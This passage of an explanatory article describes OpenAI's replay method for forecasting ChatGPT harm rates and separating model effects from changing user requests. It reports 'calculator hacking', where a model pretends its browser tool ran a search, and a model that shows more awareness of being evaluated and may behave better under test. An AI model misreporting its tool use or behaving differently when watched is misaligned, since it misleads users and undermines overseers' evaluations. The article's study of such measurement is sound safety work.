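4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader for each category, and use the share of replies it marks as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new version's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

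Both models can answer identical requests, so differences between their users can't affect the comparison, even if no one can infer those users' intent.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories, ranging from hateful output to lying about tools. They registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and finalised new forecasts before looking at the production results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

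### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three successive releases and nine categories of disallowed content, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times, which is little better than chance.

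According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The main preregistered test compared replay's forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates with the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, and found no overall advantage for replay (p = 0.66). Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in eight. The test's scoring rule weights common behaviours heavily, so one large error on fabricated facts (a forecast of 127 per 100,000 against an actual 322) worsened replay's result considerably.

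The largest proportional error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Replay also helps explain the two changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that production rates alone could not explain. For each release, Williams and colleagues list simulated rates for the old and new models, apparently with both answering requests originally sent to the old version. Help with violent wrongdoing fell from 26.2 to 15.9 in the simulation and from 24.9 to 15.9 in production. Hateful output rose by a factor of 1.8 in the simulation (14.3 to 25.1) and 2.2 in production. The change of model therefore probably caused at least some of the rise in hateful output, and perhaps all of it. Chance could explain the gap between 1.8 and 2.2,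 because GPT-5.2's production rate comes from only about 36 hateful replies.

### Separating the model from the requests

With two models and two sets of requests, there are four possible harm rates. In the running example they are, per 100,000:

| | Old version's requests (1% ill intent) | New version's requests (2% ill intent) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model replies | 199 | 298 |
| New model replies | 100 | 149 |

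Logs contain only the 199 and the 149, which give the crude ratio of 0.75. Replay supplies the other two figures in the table. In each column, the new model's harm rate is half the old model's. In each row, the new version's requests draw 1.5 times as many harmful replies as the old version's. The crude ratio is the product of these two factors, 0.50 × 1.5.

Williams and colleagues used the bottom row to find out why their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong. They replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's requests and again on its own. The model and the simulated environment were the same both times, so any difference had to come from the requests or from chance. They then compared GPT-5.4's replay on its own requests with its production rate, which isolates the difference between the simulated environment and the live product. The two parts multiply to give the full error:

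production rate / forecast = (production rate / replay on own requests) × (replay on own requests / replay on old requests)

One part can be above 1 and the other below it, in which case they partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the typical environment error, measured with GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, had fallen to a factor of 1.2.

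### What the 2.5-fold figure says about confounding

A factor of 2.5 is large for a comparison of model versions, even though it is small compared with 21. Two identical models could show a crude ratio of 2.5 or 0.4 if their requests differed that much. Nine of the 20 categories changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a much smaller shift in requests could have created or hidden changes of that size.

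An earlier release suggests that the shift in requests can even reverse the direction of the measured change. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the production rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Replay had predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8, the only one of the 13 large changes it got wrong. But GPT-5.2's simulated rate on what appear to be its own requests was 100.3. If the simulation worked the same way in both runs, GPT-5.2 produced a third less of this content than GPT-5.1 on the same requests, but 2.7 times as much on its own requests as on those earlier ones. Together, these factors imply a 1.8-fold increase, close to the 1.7-fold increase in production. The forecast would then have been right about the effect of changing the model, and the production rate would have risen because the requests changed.

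These factors reflect more than confounding by intent, because requests also change with the season, the news and the product's features. The prefixes also contain the model's own earlier replies. If GPT-5.2 joined in sexual role-play more readily, later messages in those conversations would be more explicit, and part of the 2.7 would be an effect of the model. Replaying only the first message of each conversation would remove that part, except where users had learned from earlier conversations.

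The factors also don't show how much confounding remains after adjustment for an intent flag, because they compare whole sets of requests without adjustment. The estimate of 2.5 is the largest of 20 for a single release, so chance has probably inflated it. But these were successive models in the same product. Free and paid users, or users who deliberately chose an older model, might differ by more.

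### What replay leaves out

Replaying the old version's traffic through the new model estimates how the new model changes the next reply for the old version's users, with the earlier conversation held fixed. Replaying both models gives a better estimate than comparing the new model's replay with the old model's logged replies, because errors in the simulated environment tend to cancel. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same GPT-5.5 conversations. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for multiple tests, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

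The old model's earlier turns may influence the new model's reply. If the old model has already refused twice, the new one may keep refusing, even if it would have complied at the start. Replaying one reply also can't show what the user would do next, including whether a refusal would prompt further attempts. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments.

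Replay also misses users' adaptation to a new model, which accounted for about half of the improvement in the image-generation experiment by Jahani and colleagues. Adaptation could raise or lower harm rates, since people might learn to get harmful replies deliberately or to avoid getting them by accident. The experiment used ten images per prompt to average out randomness, and generating several replies to each logged request would do the same for chatbots. This doesn't replace a large sample of requests.

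The simulation by Williams and colleagues excludes Temporary Chats, file attachments, employees, Enterprise accounts, the API, the Codex coding agent and anyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. People planning serious misuse may prefer some of these routes.

Replay also cannot measure very rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that replaying 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs three times per 100,000. One case is far too few to compare two versions. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. An intent flag is useful here even if it is often wrong. The analyst knows how heavily each group was sampled and can reverse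 the weighting exactly, so errors in the flag reduce precision without adding bias.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed recent models on WildChat, which outside researchers can use without access to private logs. The rates were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own traffic, partly because the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. But every model answered the same requests, so differences between the models' users couldn't distort the ranking. Within a category, the ranking agreed moderately well with the one in production (an average correlation of 0.57).

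Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they worked with have changed and an untested model could cause damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. When a judge was shown one real and one simulated run, it initially mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model also had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

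OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks, using replay instead of monitoring real use partly to avoid confounding. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer in replay than in real use. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model expressed this suspicion. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and these tasks were selected by how the models reacted to them.

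### Checking an adjusted estimate against replay

When a developer has both replay results and an adjusted estimate from logs, the gap between them can reveal residual confounding. In the running example, suppose the analyst adjusts for the intent flag by standardising the new version's harm rates to the old version's share of flagged conversations. The adjusted rate is 125 per 100,000, compared with 199 for the old version, a ratio of 0.63. Replaying the old version's requests through both models gives a ratio of 0.50. On a logarithmic scale, adjusting for the flag left 56% of the confounding in place, a share the analyst could not have calculated from the logs alone.

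The replay estimate and the log estimate are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Replay on the old version's traffic gives the effect among that version's users, so the log estimate has to target them too. Otherwise the estimates could differ because the versions differ more for some users than for others. Both estimates should also use the same graders, exclude the same traffic and count the same unit, preferably the first reply in each conversation.

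The next step is to rule out errors in the simulated environment. If the simulation lowered the new model's harm rate by a fifth and left the old model's unchanged, a true ratio of 0.63 would appear as 0.50 in replay, even with no residual confounding. The analyst can detect this error by replaying each model on its own requests. The old model should give 199 and the new one 149, matching the logs, but the faulty simulation would give 119 for the new one. Calculator hacking is an example of how badly a simulation can fail this check.

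Chance can also produce a gap between the replay ratio and the adjusted ratio. Replaying 200,000 conversations with each model would give a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.59 for the replay ratio, narrow enough to distinguish it from an adjusted ratio of 0.63 based on a million conversations per version. With 50,000 conversations, the interval would be about 0.36 to 0.70, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

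User adaptation is the hardest explanation to exclude, because it affects the new version's logs but not a replay of old requests. If people have learned phrasings that get harmful replies from the new version, its logged harm rate will be higher than the rate in the replay, even when both versions have the same mix of intentions. Comparing requests from people's first conversations after the launch with their later ones may show whether phrasing is changing. Randomly assigning users to versions is a stronger test. If the developer also replays the old group's requests on both models, users' choice of version can't explain a difference between the experiment's result and the replay's. Any difference left after the same checks on the environment and on chance is the effect of the version on how people use it.
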